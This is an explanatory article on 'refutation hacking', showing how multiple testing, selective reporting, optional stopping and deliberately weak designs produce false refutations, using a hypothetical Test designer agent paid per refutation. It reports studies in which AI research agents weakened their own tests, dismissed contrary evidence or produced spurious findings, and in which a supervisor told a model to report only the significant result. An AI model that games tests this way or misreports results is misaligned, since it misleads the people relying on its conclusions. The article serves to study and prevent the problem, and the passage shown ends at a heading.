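# Refutation hacking: false refutations from multiple testing and underpowered tests

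## False refutations and the statistics behind them

A false refutation is a verdict of "refuted" on a true hypothesis. Refutation hacking means raising the chance of a false refutation through the choice, number or reporting of tests, whether or not anyone intends it. Anyone who tests others' ideas can produce a false refutation, including a scientist repeating a colleague's experiment or an AI agent assigned to criticise another agent's proposals.

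Suppose an automated chemistry laboratory has two AI agents, a Proposer and a Test designer. The Proposer hypothesizes that "compound X raises yield", meaning that a reaction gives more product when X is added. The Test designer devises experiments to refute the hypothesis, and receives a reward whenever one does and nothing otherwise. In this example, the hypothesis is true. The reaction yields 70% on average without X, X adds 2 percentage points, and single batches vary around their average with a standard deviation of 4 points. The Test designer doesn't know any of this.

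### Why the Proposer does not choose the tests

People who choose the tests for their own hypothesis tend to choose ones it will pass. The classic demonstration is a guessing game that the psychologist Peter Wason ran in 1960. He told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, and they tried other triples to discover it. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" and then tries 8-10-12 gets a yes but can't tell whether the guess is right, because the triple fits both the guess and the real rule.

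In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of this game to eleven language models, all of which tried more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that contradicted it. Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode tried about seven fitting triples for every contradicting one. Models that tried more contradicting triples found the rule more often. The habit looks weaker in some newer models. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) ran a similar game with word categories on twelve models. Those without a reasoning mode used 66% to 82% of their tests to try to confirm their guess. GPT-5.2-Chat used 27% of its tests this way and solved 75% of the games, the best result of the twelve.

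Confirming tests can expose a guess that is too broad. If the Proposer claims that X works in every solvent but it works only in ethanol, trying X in a few more solvents will reveal the mistake. Confirming tests fail when the guess is too narrow. A Proposer who thinks X works only in ethanol can keep testing it in ethanol and never find out that it works in every solvent. Both games mostly involve guesses that are too narrow, so they show the habit of running confirming tests where it does the most damage.

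Neither study compared one agent with a pair, so they are also better evidence for the problem than for this particular cure. Jhaveri and colleagues got some of the benefit from prompts alone. Telling models to consider opposites or to track two complementary rules raised the success rate of the reasoning models from 42% to 56% on average. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that prompting is enough. According to the paper, working scientists ask by default what the evidence would look like if the hypothesis were wrong, and current agents do not reliably do so unprompted. A separate Test designer's only task is to ask that question.

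But a separate Test designer has its own stake in the answer. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey data and opposite goals. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. Both agents had to stick to analyses that an epidemiologist could defend. The first reported an association (p = 0.0006) and the second reported none (p = 0.855). This is one pair of runs on one dataset, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that an agent with a reason to find no correlation can report none in data where another agent finds one.

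### The null hypothesis and the two errors

Batches vary for reasons unrelated to X, so the Test designer has to run several with X and several without, and compare the averages. The null hypothesis is that there is no effect, which here means that X does not raise yield. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, reports that even people with advanced statistical training mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

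Before the experiment the laboratory fixes a significance level, written α and usually set at 5%. If the p-value comes out at α or below, the result is significant and the laboratory rejects the null hypothesis. This can go wrong in two ways:

- A false positive, or Type I error, is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. The laboratory concludes that X raises yield when it does not. When the null is true, this happens with probability α.
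- A false negative, or Type II error, is failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false. X works and the experiment misses it.

Power is the chance of avoiding the false negative when the effect has some stated size. It depends on that size, on the scatter and on the number of batches. Suppose the Test designer runs five batches with X and five without, tests only for an increase, and treats the scatter as known. The observed difference must then reach about 4.2 points to be significant at 5%, but X adds only 2 points. Even an observed rise of 3 points, more than X really adds, would give a p-value of 0.12 and count as non-significant. The power is about 20%. With fifty batches on each side, the threshold falls to 1.3 points and the power rises to about 80%.

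A power of 20% is realistic. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* cites a median power of about 36% from a survey of more than 12,000 effect sizes, and an estimate of about 21% for neuroscience.

### Two rules for calling a hypothesis refuted

A significance test either rejects a null hypothesis or fails to reject it. Turning that result into a verdict on the Proposer's hypothesis requires another rule, which determines whether a false refutation comes from a type I error (rejecting a true null) or a type II error (failing to reject a false one).

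Under the departure rule, the hypothesis predicts a definite value or no difference, and a significant departure from that prediction refutes it. Suppose the Proposer adds that X leaves the purity of the product unchanged. This claim is also the null hypothesis, so if it is true, each test has a 5% chance (α) of refuting it. Running fewer batches does not change that chance, but it makes a false claim about purity more likely to survive.

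Under the non-detection rule, the hypothesis predicts an effect, such as "X raises yield", and a non-significant result refutes it. The null hypothesis is now the denial of the Proposer's claim, so a false refutation is a false negative, and its probability is 1 minus the power. The five-batch experiment has 20% power, so it refutes the true hypothesis 80% of the time. The fifty-batch experiment does so 20% of the time. A Test designer paid per refutation therefore earns four times as much, on average, from the five-batch experiment, which also costs a tenth as much to run.

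| | Departure rule | Non-detection rule |
|---|---|---|
| The Proposer's claim | X leaves purity unchanged | X raises yield |
| Null hypothesis | The claim itself | The denial of the claim |
| Result that refutes the claim | Significant | Non-significant |
| Chance of refuting a true claim, per test | α | 1 − power |
| Chance that a false claim survives, per test | 1 − power | At most α |

A refutation from the five-batch experiment is also very weak evidence. The non-detection rule would refute the hypothesis 95% of the time if X did nothing and 80% of the time if X worked. Someone who starts at even odds should therefore still give the hypothesis a 46% chance of being true after this refutation, compared with 17% after a refutation from the fifty-batch experiment.

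In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), the psychologist Paul Meehl pointed out that greater experimental precision has opposite effects in the two fields. Physical theories usually predict a number, so a more precise experiment is a harder test for them. Psychological theories usually predict only that one group will score higher than another, which greater precision makes easier to confirm. *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990) discusses refutation. In one example, a theorist predicts a correlation of at least 0.35, and a researcher tests for it with 60% power and counts a nonsignificant result against the theory. Meehl called this "a gross abuse of the theory" and compared the researcher to a chemist who tests for acids knowing that 40% of the test papers will give the wrong answer.

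Meehl argued that the non-detection rule is still worth using because ignoring failed predictions is worse. If researchers count only the successful predictions, every theory ends up confirmed, including the worthless ones.

A system's description does not always make clear which rule it uses. *ULTRADISCOVERY*, a 2026 paper, describes a version of a discovery agent that must give each candidate explanation a next step and a predicted result, worded so that any other result refutes the explanation. This is a departure rule, but the system counts contradictions instead of running a statistical test, so no α sets how often noise alone would contradict a true explanation.

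*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, whose agents design and run "falsification experiments" with strict control of Type I error. These experiments try to falsify the null hypothesis, for instance that a certain gene does *not* regulate a certain protein. POPPER therefore keeps the rate of accepting a false research hypothesis below α, but its guarantee does not limit how often it fails to accept a true one.

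The α in the table's departure column assumes that the prediction holds exactly, which is rare outside physics. Meehl reported a survey of 57,000 Minnesota high school seniors in which all 105 pairings of 15 variables, such as birth order and liking for school, showed significant relationships. If X shifts purity by a hundredth of a point, a large enough experiment will refute "unchanged". That refutation is false if the Proposer meant unchanged for practical purposes rather than exactly unchanged.

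Every prediction also depends on assumptions beyond the hypothesis, for example that the supply of X has not degraded and that the instruments work. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which. A fifty-batch experiment on a spoiled supply of X will probably seem to refute a true hypothesis, and a power calculation that assumed a good supply does not account for this risk.

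### Refuted, survived and inconclusive

The non-detection rule is harmful because it gives two different situations the same verdict. A non-significant result can mean that the effect is absent or that the experiment was too insensitive to detect it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* explains that the p-value does not distinguish between these cases. A rule needs three verdicts to separate them.

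Suppose the batches with and without X have the same average yield. With five batches on each side, the data are compatible with any true effect between −4.2 and +4.2 points (a 90% confidence interval). That range includes both zero and the 2 points that X really adds, so the experiment rules out neither the hypothesis nor its denial, and the verdict is *inconclusive*. With fifty batches on each side, the range shrinks to between −1.3 and +1.3 points. If the Proposer had predicted a rise of at least 2 points, the hypothesis is *refuted*, because the range excludes every value it predicted. The exclusion rule allows refutation only on these grounds. If the fifty-batch experiment had instead shown a 2-point rise, with a range from 0.7 to 3.3, the hypothesis would have *survived*, because the result matched its prediction in a test that could well have gone against it. Survival is weaker than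 proof, because something other than X may have caused the rise.

Fa and Culjak's vitamin D agents show how easily an inconclusive result can be mistaken for a negative one. The agent told to find no correlation reported its result per unit of vitamin D, and the other agent reported per ten units. Put on the same scale, the "no correlation" analysis allows for anything from a drop of 0.05 points on the depression questionnaire to a rise of 0.06. The other agent's estimate, a drop of 0.045, lies inside that range, so the "no correlation" result does not refute it.

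Human researchers also confuse inconclusive results with evidence of no effect. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, a large effort to repeat published experiments, examined 15 original findings of no effect. By one of its criteria, a replication succeeded if both it and the original were non-significant, and 11 of the 15 passed. In *Replication of "null results"*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023) instead checked whether the data in both experiments ruled out effects larger than 0.74 standard deviations, a generous margin. Only 4 of the 15 pairs did, and the other 11 were inconclusive. Pawel and colleagues add that anyone can meet the non-significance criterion almost at will by making the replication small enough.

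POPPER has only two outputs, validated and unvalidated, so "unvalidated" covers both false hypotheses and hypotheses that have not been tested well enough. Treating it as "refuted" would apply the non-detection rule. In one of POPPER's worked examples, on whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the immune protein interleukin-2, the first experiment gave a p-value of 1.0. POPPER kept testing, and two later experiments gave p-values of 0.0088 and 0.00047. A Test designer rewarded under the non-detection rule would have stopped after the first experiment, because that result would already have earned the reward.

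### Names for the practice

P-hacking, the familiar abuse of significance tests, usually produces false support for the researcher's own hypothesis rather than false refutations. Researchers adjust their data collection or analysis until a favoured effect becomes significant, for instance by dropping outliers or by stopping data collection as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05.

"Reverse P-hacking" is one of two names in the literature on human research for pushing results towards non-significance. *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred* (Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term. Chuard and colleagues looked at 250 animal behaviour papers that checked whether the treatment and control groups differed at the outset in ways that might distort the results. About 5% of such papers should report a significant difference by chance alone, but only 1.6% did.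 Chuard and colleagues could not tell whether researchers had manipulated the numbers or just left out significant differences, but they thought omission the simpler explanation.

The term "null hacking" goes back to a 2018 preprint by Protzko. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, define it as the motivated pursuit of null results by researchers repeating someone else's study. They argue that these researchers have an incentive to do this because overturning a known finding attracts more attention than confirming it. They disclose that they were parties to the dispute they used as their example, over whether asking people about "being a voter" raises turnout.

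Neither name quite covers refutation hacking, because both describe a search for non-significant results, which produces refutations only under the non-detection rule. The researchers Chuard and colleagues had in mind were also trying to protect their own experiments rather than to refute a hypothesis. Under the departure rule, a Test designer who wants to refute "X leaves purity unchanged" needs a *significant* result, and can get one by ordinary p-hacking.

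## Running many tests and reporting the failures

The simplest way to get a significant result against "X leaves purity unchanged" is to keep testing. If the claim is true, one test has a 5% chance of refuting it and a 95% chance of leaving it standing. A second test on fresh batches is independent of the first, so the claim survives both with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. It survives k independent tests with probability (1 − α)^k, and the chance that at least one of them refutes it is

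1 − (1 − α)^k.

At α = 0.05 this comes to 23% for five tests and 64% for twenty. It passes 50% at the fourteenth test.

Statisticians call the chance of at least one false rejection in a defined set of tests the family-wise error rate. Vickerstaff, Omar and Ambler (2019), in *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons*, discuss it for medical trials with several main outcomes, where two independent tests at the 5% level have a family-wise error rate of 9.8%. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, applies the same formula to AI systems that test hypotheses automatically. Two thousand tests run overnight at the 5% level would give about a hundred significant results even if every null hypothesis were true. Both papers concern false discoveries, but the same arithmetic applies to false refutations whenever the null hypothesis is the Proposer's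 own claim, because falsely rejecting it is then a false refutation.

A p-value means much less once someone has picked it out of a batch. In one task from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, a supervisor has the results of twelve experiments and tells the model to report only the significant one (p = 0.031). If all twelve null hypotheses are true and the experiments are independent, the smallest of the twelve p-values will be 0.031 or lower 31% of the time, compared with 3.1% for a single experiment.

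Tests that share data or measure related things are correlated, so they tend to fail together, and the chance of at least one failure is usually lower than the formula gives. Twenty copies of the same test have a 5% chance of producing a failure, the same as one test. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated researchers who measure several outcomes and report whichever is significant. With ten unrelated outcomes, the false-positive rate was about 40%, as the formula predicts, and it fell as the outcomes became more correlated. A mild correlation lowers the rate only a little. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* gives 34% for ten outcomes correlated at 0.2.

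Twenty tests of a true claim at the 5% level produce one false refutation on average, whether or not the tests are correlated. A test designer rewarded for each failed test therefore does equally well with correlated and independent tests. A designer rewarded only once per refuted hypothesis does better with independent tests, because correlated tests tend to fail together and the extra failures earn nothing.

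### When any non-significant result refutes

Under the non-detection rule, false negatives accumulate. Any non-significant result refutes "X raises yield", so every test has to be significant for the hypothesis to survive. If the tests are independent, the probability of this for a true hypothesis is power^k, where k is the number of tests. Vickerstaff and colleagues call this conjunctive power. Five tests with 80% power each, a respectable figure for a single experiment, will all be significant only 33% of the time, so the Test designer can report a false refutation the other 67% of the time.

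At more typical levels of power, a false refutation is almost certain. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* calculates that five experiments with 36% power would all succeed with probability 0.006, and treats such a run as a sign that someone has hidden the failures. Five honestly reported experiments on a true hypothesis, each with that power, will therefore include at least one failure 99.4% of the time.

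Lowering α for each test, the standard correction for multiple testing, reduces false refutations only under the departure rule. Under the non-detection rule it increases them, because a real effect is less likely to reach a stricter threshold. If the Test designer divides α by five in the example above, each test's power drops from 80% to about 56%, and the chance of at least one false refutation rises from 67% to 94%. Keeping that chance at 5% across five tests would require about 99% power in each.

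The full set of results can support a hypothesis that one of them seems to refute. Suppose X raises yield and four of the five tests detect the effect, which is the average outcome at 80% power. That result is about 14,000 times more likely if X raises yield than if it does nothing. If the Test designer reports only the test that missed the effect, the reader sees a result that is almost five times more likely if X does nothing than if it raises yield.

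### Where the extra tests come from

A Test designer rarely has to plan twenty tests, because most experiments offer that many anyway.

The most obvious way to run many tests is to measure many outcomes. Someone who finds no change in purity can go on to test colour, melting point and water content, if the Proposer's claim was loose enough to cover them. In a survey of researchers that Stefan and Schönbrodt cite, more than 60% admitted to reporting outcome measures selectively, and about 28% to leaving out some of a study's conditions.

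Splitting data into subgroups quickly increases the number of tests. Four solvents at five temperatures make twenty subgroups, and because each contains different batches, the tests are independent and the chance of at least one false refutation is the full 64%. Time windows usually overlap (purity after one day, after two days, after a week), so each extra window adds less to that chance. Extra metrics in machine learning also add less, because several scores often come from one set of predictions.

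Random seeds create more chances for a false refutation. A seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting weights, so another run with a new seed gives a nearly independent measurement of the same claim. A test designer who wants to refute "this change to training leaves accuracy unchanged" can try seeds until one shows a significant difference. Outsiders often can't check for this. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released code but only 38% had released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

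Using language models to label data gives researchers another way to run many tests, because changing the model or the prompt changes the labels and so creates a new dataset. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) counts both false positives and false negatives among the resulting errors, so labeling data this way can produce false refutations under either rule.

An AI agent can work through many of these options without anyone keeping count. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier coding agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, depending on the model. About 15 independent tests at the 5% level would produce the lower rate and 76 the higher, although the agents may not have searched this way. Some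 agents tried to correct for the number of analyses, but this did not fix the problem, because they had also used the data to decide which analyses to count. The prompt asked for a finding rather than a refutation, but under the departure rule any finding in such data counts as a refutation of a true claim of no effect.

Fa and Culjak reasonably argue that because agents have made extra checks so easy to run, researchers should use agents as critics, to run tests that a conclusion would be expected to fail if it were an artifact. More checks catch more false conclusions, but they also lead researchers to reject more true ones if a single failed check is treated as decisive.

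### Repeated looks at growing data

A test designer can also keep testing one growing dataset, running ten batches, testing them, adding ten more, testing all twenty, and stopping as soon as the result is significant. Each new test reuses the earlier data, so the results are correlated and the error rate grows more slowly than it would with separate experiments.

In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published the classic calculation of how repeated looks at accumulating data raise the chance of a false positive. They assumed a true null hypothesis and a test at the 5% level at each equally spaced look. The chance of at least one significant result is 14.2% after 5 looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000, according to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives more values, which appear below beside the results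 for independent tests.

| Number of tests or looks | Departure rule, independent tests | Departure rule, repeated looks | Non-detection rule, independent tests with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 36% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 89% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | over 99.9% |

*Chance of refuting a true hypothesis when any one failure counts*

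The early looks at the data raise the risk of a false refutation the most, because each later look adds proportionally less new data. However, *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that in most typical situations, someone who can keep collecting data forever and stops at the first significant result is certain to get one.

In a survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 of the investigators had analysed their results while the trial was still running, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. Pocock took data from a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma and treated them as if the organisers had planned to analyse the results five times. At the fifth analysis, tumours had responded in 34% of patients on one combination and 53% on the other, with a p-value of about 0.04. If this had been the only analysis, it would have counted as a refutation of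 the claim that the two combinations work equally well. With five analyses, a p-value has to be 0.0158 or lower to keep the overall error rate at 5%, and none of the five was. Pocock called the difference "interesting but inconclusive".

Under the non-detection rule, the Test designer instead wants a non-significant result and stops at the first one. This usually happens at the first look, when there is least data. If the fifty-batch yield experiment from the previous section includes a look after five batches on each side, that look alone has an 80% chance of refuting the true hypothesis. Later looks add little to the risk of a false refutation, which comes from judging the hypothesis on too little data.

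### One large test or twenty small ones

Suppose X leaves purity unchanged, and the laboratory allows 200 batches to test that claim. The Test designer can spend them all on one test, with 100 batches on each side, or on twenty separate tests of ten batches each. Under the departure rule, the single large test has a 5% chance of refuting the claim. Each small test also has a 5% chance, so the chance that at least one of the twenty refutes the claim is 64%.

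If the claim is true and the Test designer is rewarded for each refuted hypothesis, the second plan's expected reward is almost thirteen times as large as the first's. If the reward is for each failed test, it is twenty times as large. The Test designer doesn't know whether the claim is true, so we also need to compare the plans when it is false. Suppose X shifts purity by 0.4 standard deviations. The single large test detects this about 81% of the time, and at least one of the twenty small tests detects it about 87% of the time. Splitting the budget therefore doesn't reduce the Test designer's expected reward in this case, and greatly increases it when the claim is true.

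The laboratory gets much weaker evidence for its money from the split plan. Someone who starts at even odds between "unchanged" and a shift of that size should give "unchanged" a 6% chance after a refutation from the large test, but a 42% chance after one from the split plan.

Something similar may already happen to human researchers. *Current Incentives for Scientists Lead to Underpowered Studies with Erroneous Conclusions* (Higginson and Munafò, 2016) models scientists who try to get the most career benefit from limited effort. With parameter values from the scientific literature, the best strategy was to spend most of that effort on small studies with 10% to 40% power, and half of the published studies then reached wrong conclusions. The model rewards novel findings rather than refutations, but a refutation of an accepted claim can also be novel.

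A reader who sees only the failed test can't tell which plan produced it. A report of ten batches and a p-value of 0.03 would read the same if the Test designer had run only that test, because the p-value is calculated from those ten batches and isn't affected by the other nineteen tests. The result may look impressive, because a difference in a ten-batch test has to be at least 1.2 standard deviations to be significant. A reader who had all 200 batches could pool them into one large test and restore the 5% error rate. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* makes the same point about repeated looks, which are hard to detect from the data without knowing how the researcher collected them.

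When the Test designer is an AI agent, rerunning it can partly correct this problem. Gunsilius and colleagues reset the agent, rerun it on subsamples of the data, and check whether it picks the same analysis more often when that analysis looks significant. They use the difference to correct the original p-value, which brought the false-positive rate back to near 5% in their simulations. This method requires access to the agent and the full dataset, and a reader with one failed test has neither.

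The Test designer is reporting a verdict on the hypothesis, and any of the twenty tests could have triggered it, so the Proposer faces the family-wise error rate for all twenty. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that an error rate belongs to the inference a researcher reports, not to other inferences the researcher planned and left out. On this view, the reported ten-batch test still has an error rate of 5%. That seems right for a narrow conclusion about that one test, but the paper also says that a conclusion resting on a series of tests is a different inference with its own family-wise error rate.

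### When one counterexample is enough

The number of tests is irrelevant when one of them finds an exact counterexample, because a single counterexample refutes a universal claim. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. That one case refutes the claim that the formula always gives primes, despite the forty successes before it.

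The same applies to a program that is supposed to sort any list correctly. A Test designer can try a million lists and report only the one that comes out in the wrong order. A correct program cannot fail a correct check, so α is zero and the error rate, 1 − (1 − α)^k, stays zero for any number of lists k. Readers don't need to know about the other 999,999 lists, because anyone can run the failing one again. A reward per refutation is much safer here, and the Test designer should search as widely as possible. Ding and colleagues make a related distinction among AI research systems, whose results are easiest to trust when a proof checker or another automatic verifier judges them.

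Noisy measurements are different because the Test designer never observes the counterexample directly. Suppose the claim is that X leaves purity unchanged in every solvent. The reply is still right that a single solvent in which X really changed the average purity would refute the claim. But the Test designer has only found a significant difference in one solvent. Even if the claim is true, about one test in twenty will produce such a difference, so one failure among twenty solvents is to be expected.

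*ULTRADISCOVERY* counts contradictions, which works if the same action always produces the same result. If results vary by chance, a true explanation will accumulate contradictions just because it is tested for longer.

Repeating the failed test on fresh batches makes a noisy counterexample more reliable. If a solvent counts against the claim only when it fails twice in a row, the chance of a false refutation across twenty solvents falls from 64% to about 5%. But more false claims also survive, because if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real exception, both tests will detect it only 64% of the time.

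## Designs too weak to detect the predicted effect

Under the non-detection rule, a false refutation is a false negative, so a test designer can usually produce one with a single weak test.

### What power depends on

Power rises with the size of the effect, the sample size and α, and falls with the scatter in the measurements. Suppose the laboratory runs n batches with compound X and n without, and single batches scatter around their average with standard deviation σ. The observed difference between the two averages will miss the true difference by a typical amount, the standard error:

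SE = σ × √(2/n)

If the true difference is δ, the power of a two-sided test at the 5% level is approximately

power ≈ Φ(δ/SE − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution that lies below x. The 1.96 comes from α. A result is significant when the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and a stricter α replaces 1.96 with a larger number. X adds 2 points to the yield and σ is 4 points, so with 64 batches per group SE is 0.71 points, δ/SE is 2.83, and the power is Φ(0.87), or about 81%.

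X's effect is therefore half a standard deviation. The table gives the power to detect it at several sample sizes, with a small correction because a laboratory normally has to estimate σ from the same batches.

| Batches per group | Smallest significant difference | Power | Chance of falsely refuting "X raises yield" (non-detection rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 points | 94% | 6% |
| 64 | 1.4 points | 80% | 20% |
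| 40 | 1.8 points | 60% | 40% |
| 20 | 2.6 points | 34% | 66% |
| 10 | 3.8 points | 18% | 82% |

These tests are two-sided, so they also test for a fall in yield. They therefore need 64 batches per group for 80% power, compared with 50 in the earlier one-sided experiment.

Halving the effect quadruples the number of batches needed, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, simulated sets of 100,000 experiments with an effect of one standard deviation, twice the size of X's. Power was 78% with sixteen observations per group, 46% with eight and 22% with four.

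Whoever picks the effect size for a power calculation can make almost any experiment look adequate by assuming a large effect. A Test designer who assumes that X adds 4 points can truthfully report 80% power with 17 batches per group. If the Proposer predicted only 2 points, the same experiment has 29% power to detect the predicted effect.

Published research often has power this low. *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power* reports median power of 12% for small effects, 44% for medium ones and 73% for large ones in recent psychology and cognitive neuroscience. By convention a medium effect is half a standard deviation, so the typical study there would miss an effect the size of X's more often than it would detect it. Colquhoun quotes similar figures (18%, 48% and 83%) from Cohen's 1962 survey of 70 studies.

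A single median can mislead, though. *Power-up* (Nord, Valton and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed the 730 neuroscience studies behind the well-known estimate of 21% and found that power varied widely between subfields. It was lowest in topics where the pooled evidence showed no effect, which is unavoidable because a study can't have much power to detect an effect of about zero.

### Weak designs that look careful

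Using a small sample is the easiest way to lower power, but also the easiest to notice. The Test designer can instead keep all 64 batches per group and weaken the experiment in other ways, most of which sound like good practice.

One way to weaken a test is to use an unreliable measure. Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of measurements that comes from real differences rather than measurement error. Suppose the 4-point scatter comes entirely from real differences between batches, and the Test designer measures yield with a quick assay whose own error also has a standard deviation of 4 points. The reliability is then 0.5, the total scatter rises to 5.7 points, and the effect shrinks from 0.5 to 0.35 standard deviations. Power falls from 80% to about 51%. The Test designer can defend the assay as cheap or widely used. Measuring every batch twice and averaging would raise power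 to 63%.

A weak treatment reduces power more. If X's effect is proportional to its dose and the Test designer uses half the dose, perhaps citing safety, the expected rise is 1 point and the power is 29%.

The choice of conditions also affects power. Suppose the Proposer claims that yield rises steadily with the amount of X, and that 10 grams add 2 points. A test that has 80% power when it compares 0 grams with 10 grams has only about 9% when it compares 4 grams with 6 grams, because the expected difference is then 0.4 points. The Test designer can still justify the narrower comparison by saying that factories use amounts in that range. An improvement is also harder to detect in a reaction that already yields 99% without X, since X can add at most 1 point.

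A strict α also reduces power, though it looks more rigorous than any of these. With 64 batches per group, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts the power from 80% to 59%, and lowering it to 0.001 cuts the power to 30%. Colquhoun recommends 0.001 for anyone who wants to announce a discovery, which is sensible if the worry is false positives. But a Test designer could cite this advice, apply the threshold under the non-detection rule without adding batches, and refute a true hypothesis 70% of the time.

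Modest reductions in sample size, dose and reliability also add up. Using 40 batches per group instead of 64 lowers the power to 60%. Using three-quarters of the dose alone lowers it to 56%, and using a measure with a reliability of 0.7 alone lowers it to 65%. A reviewer might accept any one of these, but an experiment with all three has 28% power.

In computational research, the Test designer may also generate the data and so decide how strong the signal is. A large sample does not then make a refutation trustworthy. If the designer simulates a million batches in which X adds almost nothing, the test will only give a precise estimate of the tiny effect the designer built in.

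People who defend a failed hypothesis also argue that the test was too weak. In 2025 Harmon-Jones and colleagues blamed weak manipulations and insensitive measures for some failed replications in psychology. The Replication Index blog post *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods* objects that original studies get less of this scrutiny. The objection is fair, since almost any experiment has some feature that a disappointed Proposer can call too weak. The Proposer's complaint is more convincing if they said before the experiment what dose and measure the test needed.

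Choices made after the data are collected can also hide an effect, but they do not change the study's design. One example is the choice of which background variables to adjust for, which was at issue in the dispute over the voter study.

### AI agents that refuted hypotheses on weak tests

AI agents have already announced refutations based on tests like these. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research questions from published papers to eight agent set-ups, each a language model combined with software that lets it search and run code. For each question, the agent proposed a hypothesis, tested it, wrote a paper and reviewed its own paper. The 800 runs make up a dataset called AutoResearchEval. A judge agent read the code, logs and reports from each run and labelled them using a list of 45 failure patterns, which human experts had developed by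 reading runs.

The example for pattern D.2, confirmation bias, comes from an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It generated synthetic data to test how well models can recognise slip, and announced "hypothesis refuted" because no model exceeded 85% accuracy. The slip signal in that data had an amplitude of about 0.15, whereas in the agent's earlier version the amplitude was between 0.4 and 1.2 and accuracy had reached 100%. In its paper, the agent called it plausible that its synthetic data was harder than real data, then dismissed the possibility with three arguments that didn't address it.

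Fei and colleagues conclude that the agent engineered the failure. The change could also have been innocent, since a task on which a model scores 100% leaves no room to compare models, so it is reasonable to make it harder. But then the agent needed evidence of how strong a real slip signal is. Without it, both the 100% and the failure to reach 85% mainly reflect the amplitude the agent picked. Scoring the models on more simulated cases would have measured their accuracy more precisely but not raised it, so a power calculation based on sample size alone would not have revealed the problem.

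In the example for pattern D.7, an agent running GLM-5.2 tested whether a model benefits from a component that combines text with other signals. It built its own dataset, using a formula that capped how much the text could contribute. When it reviewed its own paper, the agent noted that the dataset might have left nothing for any model to gain from the combination, but it still concluded that the strong version of the claim was "refuted". Fei and colleagues say that the agent should have rebuilt the dataset or concluded that it couldn't settle the question.

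Two other cases resemble weak treatments and insensitive measures:

- An agent running MiniMax-M3 tried to reproduce a robot-grasping method that succeeds 82% to 91% of the time in the original paper. It used images with about 3,000 times fewer pixels and trained for 12 passes through the data instead of 139. Its version succeeded 0% of the time, and the agent declared the hypothesis "falsified in its strong form". Its own report listed the lower resolution and shorter training among the reasons for the gap.
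- Another MiniMax-M3 agent reported that one kind of battery wear was practically undetectable from voltage readings, contradicting the paper it had started from. An error in units had made its simulated signal ten times too small.

The conclusions in the slip, text and grasping cases all scored zero for agreement with the published papers. This suggests that the refutations were false, although published papers can also be wrong.

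Each of these agents was both Proposer and Test designer, and none was rewarded for refutations. Their instructions were to state a falsifiable hypothesis, say what result would prove it wrong, and hedge if the evidence was weak. Fei and colleagues write that an agent protected a favoured conclusion, but they are inferring that motive from its logs. A Test designer rewarded for each refutation would have a reason to do deliberately what these agents may have done by accident.

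The judge found that the agent ignored evidence against the conclusion it favoured in 258 of the 800 runs (32%, pattern D.2), and noted such evidence but left the conclusion unchanged in 486 (61%, pattern D.7). The grasping case illustrates feasibility misjudgement, a pattern found in 79 runs (10%). None of these figures is a rate of false refutation. In many of the D.2 and D.7 runs, the agent's conclusion was probably that the hypothesis was right.

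The counts also include some errors by the judge. It agreed with human experts on 92% of decisions about whether a pattern was present in the 50 runs they had labelled, but Fei and colleagues don't give the agreement rate for each pattern. The differences between models are large enough to matter in practice. D.7 appeared in 44 of the 100 runs by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 73 of those by MiniMax-M3.

The judge found only three runs, all borderline, in which agents made the opposite mistake of inventing flaws in sound work. But these agents were reviewing their own papers, and they might make this mistake more often when reviewing someone else's hypothesis.

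### Low power under the departure rule

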